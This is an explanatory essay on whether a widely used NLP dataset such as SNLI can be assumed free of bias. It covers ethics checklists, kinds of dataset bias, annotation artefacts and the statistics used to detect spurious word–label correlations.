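# Why a dataset's wide use does not show that it is free of bias: claims of bias-free empirical work in NLP

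## The claim that a widely used dataset needs no check for bias

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds and tests systems for handling human language, such as translation programs, search engines and chatbots. Most NLP papers report experiments, and nearly every experiment depends on a dataset, a collection of texts, usually with labels, on which researchers train or test a system. A dataset can have a bias, which is a systematic skew that distorts a stated use of the dataset or disadvantages a group of people. For example, if nearly all the nurses in a collection of texts are women, a system that learns from those texts may make mistakes about male nurses. NLP conferences have therefore begun to ask authors about the contents of their data and the risks of their work.

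Some authors say that bias is not a concern because their data are public, popular and well studied. If that reason is good enough, much of the field has no need to check for bias, since most NLP papers use datasets that someone else made.

### How a dataset comes about and why others reuse it

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is one of the field's best-known datasets, and it was made in the usual stages. It is a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, the premise "A man in a red jacket is mending a bicycle" entails "A person is repairing something", contradicts "The man is asleep", and leaves open "The bicycle belongs to his daughter".

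*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) describes how SNLI's makers took their premises from Flickr30k, a corpus of image captions. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then wrote the hypotheses. For each caption, a worker had to write one sentence that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that it leaves open. The worker therefore wrote each sentence to fit a label that was already set. For the evaluation data, several workers then checked each pair, and the majority vote became the final label.

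The last stage is splitting the data. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports that SNLI has 549,367 pairs for training, 9,842 for development and about 9,800 for testing. Researchers train a system on the first part, use the development part to choose between versions, and hold back the test part until the end so that the final score is based on new items. The test items are new only in a limited sense, because they come from the same captions and writing instructions as the training items. MultiNLI, the successor to SNLI, partly addresses this by covering a broader range of styles and topics and by including two development sets, one from the same sources as the training data and one from different sources.

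Other datasets are made differently. For example, a team may collect posts from a social network and pay annotators to mark the abusive ones. An annotator is a person, or now often a language model, that writes or labels items. However a dataset is made, somebody has to decide which texts to include, what to tell the annotators, whom to hire and how to settle disagreements. Later users download the results of these decisions in one file, often with only a short description of how the dataset was made.

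A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule. For SNLI the rule is accuracy, the share of test pairs that a system labels correctly. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) calls standardized benchmarks central to evaluating and comparing models in NLP. It adds that large language models have exposed shortcomings in existing benchmarks that have no clear solution yet.

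Researchers reuse datasets mostly for practical reasons. Few teams can pay for half a million written sentences, and SNLI and MultiNLI attracted users partly because they were large enough for deep learning methods, which need a great deal of data. Comparison matters as much as cost, because a score of 85% means little unless readers can compare it with the scores of earlier methods on the same test. Each paper that reports a result on a benchmark therefore gives other researchers a reason to use it.

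As a result, research concentrates on a few datasets. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) found that three datasets dominated research on abusive language, especially studies that proposed new detection systems. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found a similar pattern outside NLP. It counted 81 datasets across 324 papers with experiments on reducing bias in classifiers. Of these datasets, 48 appeared in only one paper each, while Adult, a table of census records, appeared in 77% of the papers. The figures for text datasets may well differ, but in both fields the "widely used" datasets are a small group that accounts for a large share of the published results.

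### Where authors make claims about bias

Authors can discuss bias mainly in two places, an ethics section in the paper and a checklist submitted with it. Both are fairly recent. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, held its first conference with an ethics advisory committee in 2021. The call for papers for its annual meeting that year offered authors extra space to discuss ethics but did not require them to do so.

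Benotti and Blackburn (2022), in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, examined what authors wrote in their ethics sections. Of the 572 long papers at the conference they studied, 90 (15.7%) had such a section; a year later the share was 23.3%. They read all 90 sections and noted whether each one mentioned who might benefit from the work, who might be harmed, and whether the harm might fall mostly on vulnerable groups. They found benefits in 74% of the sections, harms in 52% and vulnerable groups in 23%. Papers that had gone through the conference's ethics review mentioned harms more often than the others (69% against 43%). This may be because reviewers' questions draw out answers that authors would not volunteer, or because reviewers picked out the papers with more obvious harms.

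A fifth of the sections addressed none of the three topics. Benotti and Blackburn call most of these "disclaimers", short statements, for instance that the work has no risks or that a review board approved it. Some disclaimers rest on a more subjective judgement, that the work raises no ethical issues beyond those of established NLP applications. This resembles the appeal to a popular dataset, since both treat established practice as a reason for having nothing to add. Benotti and Blackburn do not object to disclaimers as such, but they worry that the disclaimer could become a template that supervisors pass on to new students. Because they group bias with misuse and system failure under harms, they give no separate figure for claims about bias.

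Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, built a larger collection by extracting 1,580 statements of ethical concern from papers in ACL's online archive. They compared these with the concerns of professionals and the general public in a survey of 200 people. The collection does not cover the reasons that authors give for having no concerns.

The Responsible NLP Research Checklist is more systematic. Authors who submit to ACL conferences usually do so through ACL Rolling Review, a shared peer-review system, and fill in the checklist as part of the submission form. It has 18 detailed questions under five headings. Authors must cite the relevant section of the paper for each "yes" and, for each "no", explain why or supply what is missing. A "no" is not in itself a ground for rejection, but a submission that systematically omits both section references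 and explanations faces rejection without review.

None of the 18 questions asks outright whether a dataset is biased. Three come near it:

- **A2** asks whether the authors discussed potential risks of the work. The guidance counts fairness among these risks, and it asks whether the research contributes to "bias confirmation" or to the over- or underexposure of particular languages and topics.
- **B4** asks what steps the authors took to check the data for offensive content and for information that identifies individuals. Authors should say how they checked, for example with a script or by reading a sample.
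- **B5** asks for documentation of the data: the domains, languages and linguistic phenomena it covers and the demographic groups it represents.

All three apply whether authors built a dataset or only used it. Under B5 of the ACL Rolling Review guidance, authors should report the language of their data "even if it is commonly-used benchmarks". Under B6, on statistics, they should give the sizes of the training, validation and test parts "even for commonly-used benchmark datasets". The stated reason is that readers need this context to interpret a result, since a small difference in accuracy may be meaningful on a large test set but meaningless on a small one. Authors should therefore describe even a popular dataset, but the guidance does not directly address whether popularity excuses them from checking it for bias.

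Authors who want to document a dataset they reuse may be unable to do so fully, because its makers may not have recorded some details. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* adopted the data statement, a standard format for describing datasets, and found that the original publications sometimes lacked the information needed to fill it in.

### What the published checklists show

Conferences did not usually publish completed Responsible NLP checklists. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) required every accepted paper's checklist to appear as an appendix, starting with that year's Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), one of the largest in the field. The aims were transparency and more careful answers, on the theory that people think harder about a form that colleagues will read.

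Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 73,922 checklist responses from 3,214 papers. Of these papers, 1,809 came from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a second track for work with a narrower contribution or a less exhaustive evaluation. Jinnath and Zhao used a language model to extract the answers from the PDF files. They compared 2,911 extracted items with the originals by hand and found three errors, so the extraction looks sound.

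By Jinnath and Zhao's count, 53% of main-track papers did not discuss potential risks, the subject of question A2. Across all questions, main-track papers gave 2,074 "no" answers that called for an explanation, and 44.9% of these had an explanation of ten words or fewer or none at all, including 213 where the box was empty. Findings papers did about the same. Question B4, on offensive and identifying content, had the lowest rate of "yes" answers among the questions about data. Jinnath and Zhao guess that researchers may feel the question has little to do with them because their datasets are public, but they did not test this.

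The study describes the authors in the 53% as dismissing risks, which is a strong word for what the form records. It graded only 223 "no" answers to A2, about 12% of main-track papers, so much of the 53% probably chose "not applicable". They may have thought about bias and found none, or not thought about it at all. A "yes" doesn't guarantee that a paper discusses risks either, since some papers pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters. Carelessness also makes the answers less reliable. In the main track, 281 checklists contained at least one contradiction, such as a "no" to having used any data or code followed by a "yes" to having documented it.

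The grading method is the bigger limitation for the appeal to popularity. Jinnath and Zhao graded explanations by length alone, counting anything above ten words as adequate, and they acknowledge that this is crude. The sentence "We use only popular public datasets that earlier work has analysed in detail" would pass because it has thirteen words. They did not count how often authors give that reason, or any other, so nobody knows how common the appeal is. The released corpus contains the text of every explanation, so someone could find out by reading and classifying them.

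### Appeals to public and popular data

*The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), a paper on systems that analyse how the parts of a text relate to one another, is one example. Its ethics section states that the experiments "do not have any significant ethical concerns" because the work involves no sensitive or personal data and no human subjects. The section names the datasets, most of which are established corpora. It warns of societal bias in the pretrained models that the experiments depend on, but not in the datasets.

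*Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) follows nearly the same pattern four years later. Its authors anticipate no significant ethical concerns and connect the openness of their datasets with privacy and transparency. They discuss hidden biases only in the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which may have absorbed prejudices from their training data. They do not ask whether the four datasets they use to train and score their systems might also be biased.

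Other papers rely on the people who built the data to have checked it. *Averaging Bias* (2026), which reuses three public benchmarks, addresses data safety by noting that "content filtering was conducted when the creators built the original datasets". It also admits that some documents may still contain offensive material, so it does not rely entirely on that filtering.

In the checklists, authors often mention that their data is public when answering a question that isn't about bias. The form published with *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* contains the sentence "We only use publicly available datasets with clearly stated licenses", which is a good reply to the question it answers, about licences. For B4 and B5, the same form refers readers to sections of the paper.

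The most direct appeal to popularity comes from outside NLP. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025), which works mainly with image datasets, describes its benchmarks as "previously published and widely used in the research community". The description answers a question about ethics board approval on the checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper gives wide use as part of the reason why no approval was necessary. It does not offer wide use as evidence that the data were free of bias, which would have been odd in a paper about the biases that models learn.

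Many authors who reuse public data warn that it may be biased. *Near-Negative Distinction* (2022) relies entirely on annotations that others had released, and it warns that they may contain gender, age and racial biases that could spread to models. *Personalized Benchmarking with the Ludwig Benchmarking Toolkit* (2021) admits to "limited knowledge as to how the datasets were curated" in some cases and says that the data may contain harmful biases. These two papers had no more control over their data than the others did, so reusing data does not force authors to offer reassurance about bias.

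### The argument in six steps

None of these texts gives a complete argument that a dataset's popularity shows it is free of bias. One mentions wide use, another mentions the creators' care, and two examine the models for bias but not the datasets. The following argument reconstructs the reasoning an author would need to get from "everyone uses this dataset" to "our experiments raise no concern about bias".

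1. The dataset is widely used.
2. Researchers have analysed it before.
3. If it had a serious bias, use or analysis would have brought that bias to light.
4. No serious bias in it is known.
5. So the dataset has no serious bias.
6. So the experiments that use it are free of bias.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are factual claims about a particular dataset. A reader can check step 1 using citation counts and download figures, and steps 2 and 4 by searching the literature. In step 4, an author may mean "we know of no serious bias" or "nobody has reported one". Only the second, stronger claim requires the author to have searched the literature.

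Step 3 is also a claim about the world, but a much more general one. It concerns whether people who train and test systems on a dataset tend to notice its flaws, and whether those who study it look in the right places. A citation count cannot show that they do. Steps 1 and 2 are meant to make Step 3 believable, since people can hardly find flaws in a dataset they have never opened.

Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4 by modus tollens. According to step 3, if the dataset has a serious bias, that bias is known. According to step 4, no such bias is known. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept that the dataset has no serious bias. A more cautious author would say in step 3 that a serious bias would *probably* have come to light. Step 5 would then hold only with some probability, which would depend on how likely use and analysis were to expose the bias and on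 how plausible a bias was to begin with.

Step 6 is a second inference. It holds only if nothing else in the experiment, such as the pretrained model or the scoring rule, introduces bias, and the list omits this premise. The two ethics sections that warn about pretrained models contradict it, so accepting everything up to step 5 would not justify a claim that the experiments in those papers were free of bias.

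## What dataset bias means and whether a dataset can be free of it

Steps 5 and 6 of the argument depend on what "bias" means. NLP researchers use the word for several different things, so an author and a reader may accept the same conclusion but understand it differently. For example, an author who has looked only for stereotypes about women may call a dataset unbiased even though one common word in it predicts the answers.

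### Four kinds of dataset bias

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the texts in a dataset and the texts that a system will process in use. Suppose a team wants to know what people think of a city's restaurants and collects reviews from a website for tourists. The team will learn little about the places where residents eat, however many reviews it collects. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) defines selection bias as a difference between the people who wrote the training texts and the people whose texts the system will process.

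Label bias is a systematic error in the labels, and it can occur even in a perfectly chosen set of texts. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021) point out in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* that "That was a sick performance!" expresses approval if a teenager says it and disgust if an octogenarian does. If all the annotators labeling comments as positive or negative are over eighty, they will mislabel many of the teenagers' compliments as negative.

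An annotation artefact is a pattern, created by how people wrote or labelled the items, that lets a system predict the label without doing the task. A worker who has to contradict "A dog is running" can quickly write "A dog is not running". *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data but not in text people produce under more natural conditions. The label is correct, since the second sentence does contradict the first, but a system can guess "contradiction" from the word "not" and ignore the premise.

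Demographic bias is a skew in the groups that appear in a dataset, in how the texts portray them, or in how annotators label their language. For example, a set of quiz questions in which every scientist is a man has demographic bias.

These kinds overlap, because the first three terms describe how a skew got into the data and "demographic bias" describes whom it concerns. The octogenarians' mistakes are label bias, and also demographic bias because they concern young people's language. The link between "not" and contradiction disadvantages no particular group, but it can make a system look better at the task than it is.

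### Random errors and inductive bias

Wrong labels can come from random mistakes as well as from bias. Suppose annotators answering yes/no questions get one label in ten wrong through inattention, independently of one another. If three of them label each item and the majority decides, only about 2.8% of the final labels will be wrong, because two annotators rarely make a mistake on the same item. But if all three misread a piece of slang in the same way, the majority label will be wrong, and adding more annotators who misread it the same way won't correct it.

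Hovy and Prabhumoye count careless labelling as the simplest form of bias, which is a broader definition than the one used here. Carelessness can become bias in the narrower sense if it is uneven, for instance if annotators rush through posts in a dialect they find tiring to read. Hovy and Prabhumoye regard systematic disagreement between informed, well-meaning annotators as the harder problem. For example, "social" in "social media" can be an adjective or the first half of a compound noun, and two careful annotators with different views will disagree every time.

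Inductive bias is the set of assumptions in a learning method that let a system go beyond its examples. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. A system that has seen "good film" marked positive and "bad film" marked negative can label "good book" only if it assumes something, such as that the adjective matters more than the noun. Without any inductive bias, it could not label a new text, so nobody should want to remove this bias. An author who says an experiment is "free of bias" presumably doesn't mean this kind.

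### How loosely papers have used the word

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveys 146 papers that analyse bias in NLP systems. It includes only papers about social bias and excludes those about other senses of the word, such as inductive bias and "hypothesis-only bias", an annotation artefact in natural language inference.

Even within social bias, they found papers using one label for very different things. Some used "racial bias" for numerical representations of words in which names associated with African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans do. Others used it for sentiment systems whose scores change with the names in a sentence, or for toxicity detectors that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The toxicity detectors disadvantage the people who write the text, while the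 other two disadvantage the people it mentions, so a check for one kind of bias would not reveal the other.

Blodgett and colleagues also examined each paper's motivation. They found that 16% gave only vague motivations or none, and 32% had no apparent normative concern, often because the authors cared mainly about performance. The methods frequently did not fit the motivations. For example, thirty papers mentioned the unfair allocation of resources or opportunities, such as credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. All of these papers appeared before May 2020, so the proportions may have changed since.

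Their main recommendation is that authors state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. This also applies to authors who report that there is no bias. If authors write only that "our data raise no concerns about bias", readers cannot tell whether they are ruling out stereotypes, shortcuts to the label or poor performance for speakers of a dialect.

### The same corpus can be adequate for one use and skewed for another

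Shah and colleagues take their definition of bias from a 1981 work on standardized testing by Swinton, who wrote that "the same instrument may be biased in one application, but unbiased in another". They therefore treat bias as a property of a model in a particular application, and the same reasoning applies to a dataset.

Part-of-speech taggers are programs that mark each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers have long trained them on newswire that experts have already marked, such as *Wall Street Journal* articles from the 1980s. If a historian wants to tag the rest of the newspaper's archive from that decade, and the marked articles are a fair sample of that archive, they have no selection bias for this job, even if they include no writing by teenagers.

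Suppose a company uses the same corpus to build a tagger for messages on a social network. Hovy and Prabhumoye describe writers of such newswire as typically white, middle-aged, educated, upper-middle-class men, and they report that taggers trained on it are significantly less accurate for people under 35 and for ethnic minorities. The corpus is unchanged, but for this purpose it has a selection bias that disadvantages particular groups.

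A third researcher might want to know how newspapers wrote about women. *Bias, Subjectivity and Perspectives in Natural Language Processing*, a journal editorial, describes a study by Rao and Taboada that used two years of English newswire to examine gender bias in the news, including how consistently articles mention people in traditional gender roles. A study like this measures the skew in how the news portrays men and women, so adding articles about female executives to "correct" the corpus would ruin the measurement.

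In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by its source, and their three categories fit the newspaper corpus. Pre-existing bias comes from society. If men mostly ran business in the 1980s, business news will mostly quote men. Technical bias comes from technical limits or choices, as when a program that prepares the articles garbles names with accents. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind, as happened with the social network's tagger. Inspecting the corpus at its release could not have shown whether it would suit users who had not yet been born.

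Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition is narrower in one respect, since they call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. The link between "not" and contradiction would not meet that standard, but it counts as dataset bias here because it distorts a stated use of the dataset, measuring whether a system can do NLI.

### Bias that comes from outside the dataset

Step 6 is the inference from a sound dataset to an unbiased experiment. Hovy and Prabhumoye list five places where bias can enter NLP work: the choice of data, the annotation, the way a system represents its input, the model and the research design. Only the first two concern the dataset, so even if step 5 succeeded completely, the other three sources would remain unexamined.

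Input representations are a source of bias because most systems build on pretrained language models or word representations, which carry associations such as linking doctors with "he" more than with "she". Shah and colleagues cite an experiment on identifying whom a pronoun refers to. Even after the experimenters balanced the dataset, the language model BERT did not predict female pronouns with high probability.

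Models can also amplify imbalances in their training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in the training data, but in only 16% of the system's predictions for cooking. The amplification averaged 5 percentage points across all activities, so cooking is an extreme case. The paper measures amplification by comparing an activity's bias score in the training labels with its score in the predictions. The bias score is the share of the activity's images in which the person is, for example, a man.

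In this experiment, the model amplified a skew already present in the cooking data; it did not create bias from balanced data. That amplification matters just as much for step 6, because Shah and colleagues stress that such "overamplification" can occur without label bias or selection bias. If women really did two thirds of the cooking, a dataset showing that share would be an accurate sample, and a system trained on it could still predict that they did nearly all of it.

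A scoring rule can hide a problem that the dataset would reveal. Suppose a test set has 900 items from one group of speakers and 100 from another, in the same proportions as the system's users. System A gets 95% right for the larger group and 65% for the smaller one, which gives an overall accuracy of 92%. System B gets 91% for both. If a paper reports only overall accuracy, System A will look better, even though it gets 35% of the smaller group's items wrong. Scoring each group separately on the same test set would show this.

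Research design covers the choice of what to study. Hovy and Prabhumoye observe that researchers tend to work on languages for which data are easy to get, chiefly English, and that this work produces more data for the same languages. They suggest asking, "Would my finding still hold on another language?" Researchers also use popular datasets because they are convenient, so wide use can be part of this bias.

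Step 6 therefore doesn't hold in general. The reverse inference doesn't either, because a skewed dataset doesn't always spoil an experiment. For example, a researcher testing whether a model relies on the word "not" needs data in which that word is misleading.

### Whether any dataset could match its target exactly

Every dataset bears traces of how its makers put it together, which is one reason to doubt that any dataset is entirely free of bias. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) examined C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, three popular collections of text for training large language models. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their makers filtered it and removed duplicates in similar ways. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model to guess which collection a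 passage came from, and it was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for chance.

People can hardly tell these datasets apart. Two machine-learning researchers who tried an easier version of the task, with only C4 and FineWeb, averaged 63%, while the classifier reached 88%. Many authors would check a dataset by reading a sample of it, which would probably not have shown how these collections differ.

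*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that neural networks can also tell large, diverse image collections apart, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) calls this kind of test a widely adopted tool for measuring dataset bias. The test measures bias only indirectly. If a classifier can distinguish three collections, at most one of them can be a faithful sample of the web, but the test does not show which one or whether the differences matter.

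Finding out how much a dataset's peculiarities matter for a particular use requires testing that use. Mansour and Heckel trained one model on each text collection and measured its perplexity on that collection and the others. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On RefinedWeb, the model trained on C4 scored 46.1, while the one trained on RefinedWeb scored 35.1. On DolmaCC, the C4 model scored 33.0 and the DolmaCC model 31.9. C4's peculiarities were a substantial handicap on RefinedWeb and a slight one on DolmaCC.

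### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that a test of language understanding should meet a different standard of perfection, in which no single word gives any information about the label. A fluent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a bad review ("It's amazing that anyone finished this film") and would not judge a review by that word alone. A system that does so has learned how often reviewers use a word, which is different from learning how words combine into meanings.

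Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if, among the items containing any given word, every label is equally common. In NLI, which has three labels, a third of the items containing "cat" would be contradictions, and the same would hold for "sleeping", "the" and every other word. They accept that "amazing" is correlated with praise in film reviews, and that someone who only wants to sort reviews should use this correlation. They want to remove it only when the purpose is to test understanding, so their standard also depends on what the dataset is used for.

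Annotators would have to be inhumanly even-handed to meet it. Gardner and colleagues model a preference as follows. An annotator draws items from a perfectly balanced supply with two labels, positive and negative. Whenever an item contains "amazing" and is negative, the annotator throws it away with probability r and draws another. Out of 100 positive and 100 negative items with the word, an annotator with r = 0.1 keeps all 100 positive ones and about 90 of the negative ones. The share of positive items is then 100/190, or 52.6%. In general it is

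1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r),

which is one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and 1 when r is 1. Gardner and colleagues do not suggest that people really work like this. They use the model because it produces the kind of skew that real datasets have.

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. An annotator with a mild preference for "amazing" in positive reviews will produce the same skew in a million reviews as in a thousand, so collecting more data in the same way cannot remove it.

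Hiring more annotators helps if their preferences differ, because one person's habits offset another's, but it helps much less with habits they share. Annotators who read the same instructions and live in the same society will share some. Another option is to edit the items afterwards. Gardner and colleagues calculate that this can balance the words if the edits change the label about half the time, though only under assumptions they concede are unrealistic for language. They then examined two edited datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, edits changed the label a little less than half the time for a typical word, and almost all the words in the edited questions fell within the range chance would produce. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the skew in the words looked about the same as before.

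### Detecting a small skew

To find words that break the standard, Gardner and colleagues use a common statistic:

z = (p̂ − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of items that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those items with a given label, and p0 is the share expected without any skew. The denominator is how far p̂ would typically be from p0 by chance alone. A z of 2 therefore means that p̂ is above p0 by twice that distance.

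Suppose that 40% of the NLI items containing a certain word have the label "contradiction", when one third is expected. With 90 such items, the denominator is about 0.050 and z is 0.067/0.050, or 1.3. Chance often produces a gap like that. With 9,000 items and the same 40% share, the denominator shrinks to 0.0050 and z rises to 13.4, which chance would practically never produce. If the rejection model is extended to three labels, the share becomes 1/(3 − 2r), so an annotator would produce this skew by discarding a quarter of the non-contradictions that contain the word.

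Testing each of a dataset's many words produces false alarms. At the usual strict significance level of 1%, a test of 28,000 perfectly balanced words would flag about 280. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 1% by 28,000, the number of different words in SNLI. A word then needs a z-statistic of about 5 to count as an artefact, and a very large number of SNLI's words still exceed that threshold.

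The following invented words show how z and the size of the skew can come apart.

| Items with the word | Labelled "contradiction" | Share | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 36 | 40% | 1.3 |
| 9,000 | 3,600 | 40% | 13.4 |
| 100,000 | 34,100 | 34.1% | 5.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 3.8 |

The word with 100,000 items passes the threshold, although its share is less than one percentage point above a third. The word with ten items fails, although answering "contradiction" whenever that word appeared would be right nine times out of ten.

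Detection also depends on dataset size. When Gardner and colleagues took a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI, they found far fewer artefacts, even though the same people had written the sentences under the same instructions. *UNMASK* (2026), which proposes an automatic method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, cites their work as showing that spurious correlations become "more pronounced" as datasets grow. But in Gardner and colleagues' model, the expected skew stays the same and only the evidence for it grows, so a small dataset with no detectable artefacts may be just as skewed as a large one with thousands.

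### Whether a detectable skew matters

A high z means that a skew is probably real, but it may still be too small to matter. In the earlier example of a word with 9,000 items, a system that always answers "contradiction" when the word appears gets 3,600 of them right, 600 more than it would by guessing. In a training set the size of SNLI's, those 600 items add about a tenth of a percentage point to the system's accuracy. On its own, this skew would hardly change a comparison between two systems.

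Many small skews together could matter more, because a system can combine them. To test whether models learn these skews, Gardner and colleagues gave models trained on NLI data a single word as the entire input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 words with the lowest. For a model trained on SNLI, the predicted probability of the label was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

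So the model learned the skews, including those of ordinary words such as "for" and "to". It is less clear how much this affects its behaviour on real sentences. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may rely on a word much less when it has a whole sentence. The high-z groups may also have contained some words with large skews, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of small skews.

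### Which correlations are spurious?

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that Gardner and colleagues treat all correlations between words and labels alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" would usually leave the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would reverse it. Another group of reviewers might well dislike pizza, but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. A system that relies on "pizza" is therefore more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

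In Eisenstein's terms, the label is counterfactually invariant to "pizza", meaning that changing only that word would not change the label. He recommends concentrating on words that correlate with the label despite this invariance. Identifying them takes knowledge of the task, because z is calculated from counts and could be the same for "pizza" and "amazing".

Eisenstein also shows how strange a dataset would have to be to meet the standard in *Competency Problems*. His toy language has only sentences like "the pizza was delicious" and "the sushi wasn't great". For no part of a sentence to predict the label, reviewers would have to like pizza and sushi equally, and negation would have to occur in exactly half of the good reviews and half of the bad ones. Half of the good reviews would then read something like "the pizza wasn't disappointing". A richer language would add more conditions,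 so he concludes that datasets that meet the standard will be vanishingly rare. He would not call most other datasets biased in any reasonable sense, because ordinary habits of speech are enough to violate the standard.

His test does not settle every case. Removing "not" from a sentence often changes the label, so the label is not invariant to "not". Yet researchers became interested in spurious correlations partly because NLI systems relied on that word. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such cases are common in NLP. The label depends on the feature, so a good system must take the feature into account but not rely on it alone. Neither a balanced distribution nor invariance is the right goal for such features.

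Bell and Wang found a similar lack of agreement when they reviewed papers on spurious correlations. Very few defined "spurious" in terms of causes, as statisticians do. Most relied on one of four practical judgements: that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, that it won't hold on new data, that a person would not use it, or that it does harm. One of their examples is a system for spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays, which had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians at different hospitals place in slightly different positions. All four judgements apply to the token. The first and third do not apply to the word "amazing", which is relevant to a review and which people do use, but it can still mislead a system when the reviewer is sarcastic.

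### The limits of balancing

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) accept the reasoning in *Competency Problems* and extend it until it becomes unworkable. They imagine a training set of four reviews: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a system can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. If single words are suspect because context can reverse their meaning, so are pairs of words.

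Balancing the pairs as well would require negative items that contain "very good", and then the same problem would arise with groups of three words. Once the makers have balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, even a whole text does not predict its label, and a model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones. They accept that partial balancing can help systems cope with new data. Their argument therefore rules out a dataset without any exploitable correlations, but it does not justify leaving a large and obvious artefact in place.

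Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. Texts leave much unstated, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A system trained on data in which gifts bring joy and misery equally often would lack this default. They make an exception for social bias, since few people want a system to assume that a doctor is a man. In that case they consider balancing worthwhile, though still limited in what it can achieve.

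### Whether the word "bias" is still useful

If every dataset has some bias, a reviewer who writes only "this dataset is biased" has not yet made a criticism, because the same is true of any dataset the authors could have used instead. Hovy and Prabhumoye write that most datasets have some built-in bias and that it is often benign.

One remedy is to use a different word for harmless differences. Mansour and Heckel called their findings "bias" in an earlier version of their paper, as computer vision researchers do, but later changed the term to "fingerprints" to avoid confusion with bias about race or gender. Another remedy is to keep the word and always state which skew it refers to, how large the skew is and which use it affects. The claim is then informative again because it can be false. For example, a newspaper corpus has a selection bias for tagging teenagers' messages, but it has none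 for tagging that newspaper's archive if it is a fair sample of the archive.

The same remedy works for authors who want to say that a dataset is sound. Taken literally, "free of bias" is almost certainly false of any dataset, but "no serious bias for this use" can be true, and step 5 requires only that. To make this claim, an author has to name the use, which a citation count does not identify, and have some idea of which skews would be serious. The list of such skews can never be complete. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers know to check for age and gender, but an attribute that nobody has thought to record, such as whether the writers are left-handed, may later turn out to matter.

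## Annotation artefacts found in widely used datasets

Step 3 of the argument is that use or analysis would have revealed a serious bias. SNLI partly supports this, because researchers did find a serious annotation artefact in it. But they published the finding in 2018, three years after the dataset's release, when SNLI was already a standard benchmark.

### How crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses

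SNLI's crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis per label for each image caption. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI, explains that they were not shown the photograph so that each label would depend on the text alone. MultiNLI's makers followed a similar procedure with premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024).

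Workers can quickly write a contradiction by adding "not" or by saying that the people in the caption are asleep. If many workers do this, the words "not" and "asleep" become signs of contradiction.

### Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether such habits reveal the label. They trained fastText, a simple off-the-shelf text classifier, to predict the label from the hypothesis without the premise. FastText ignores word order, except for which pairs of words are adjacent.

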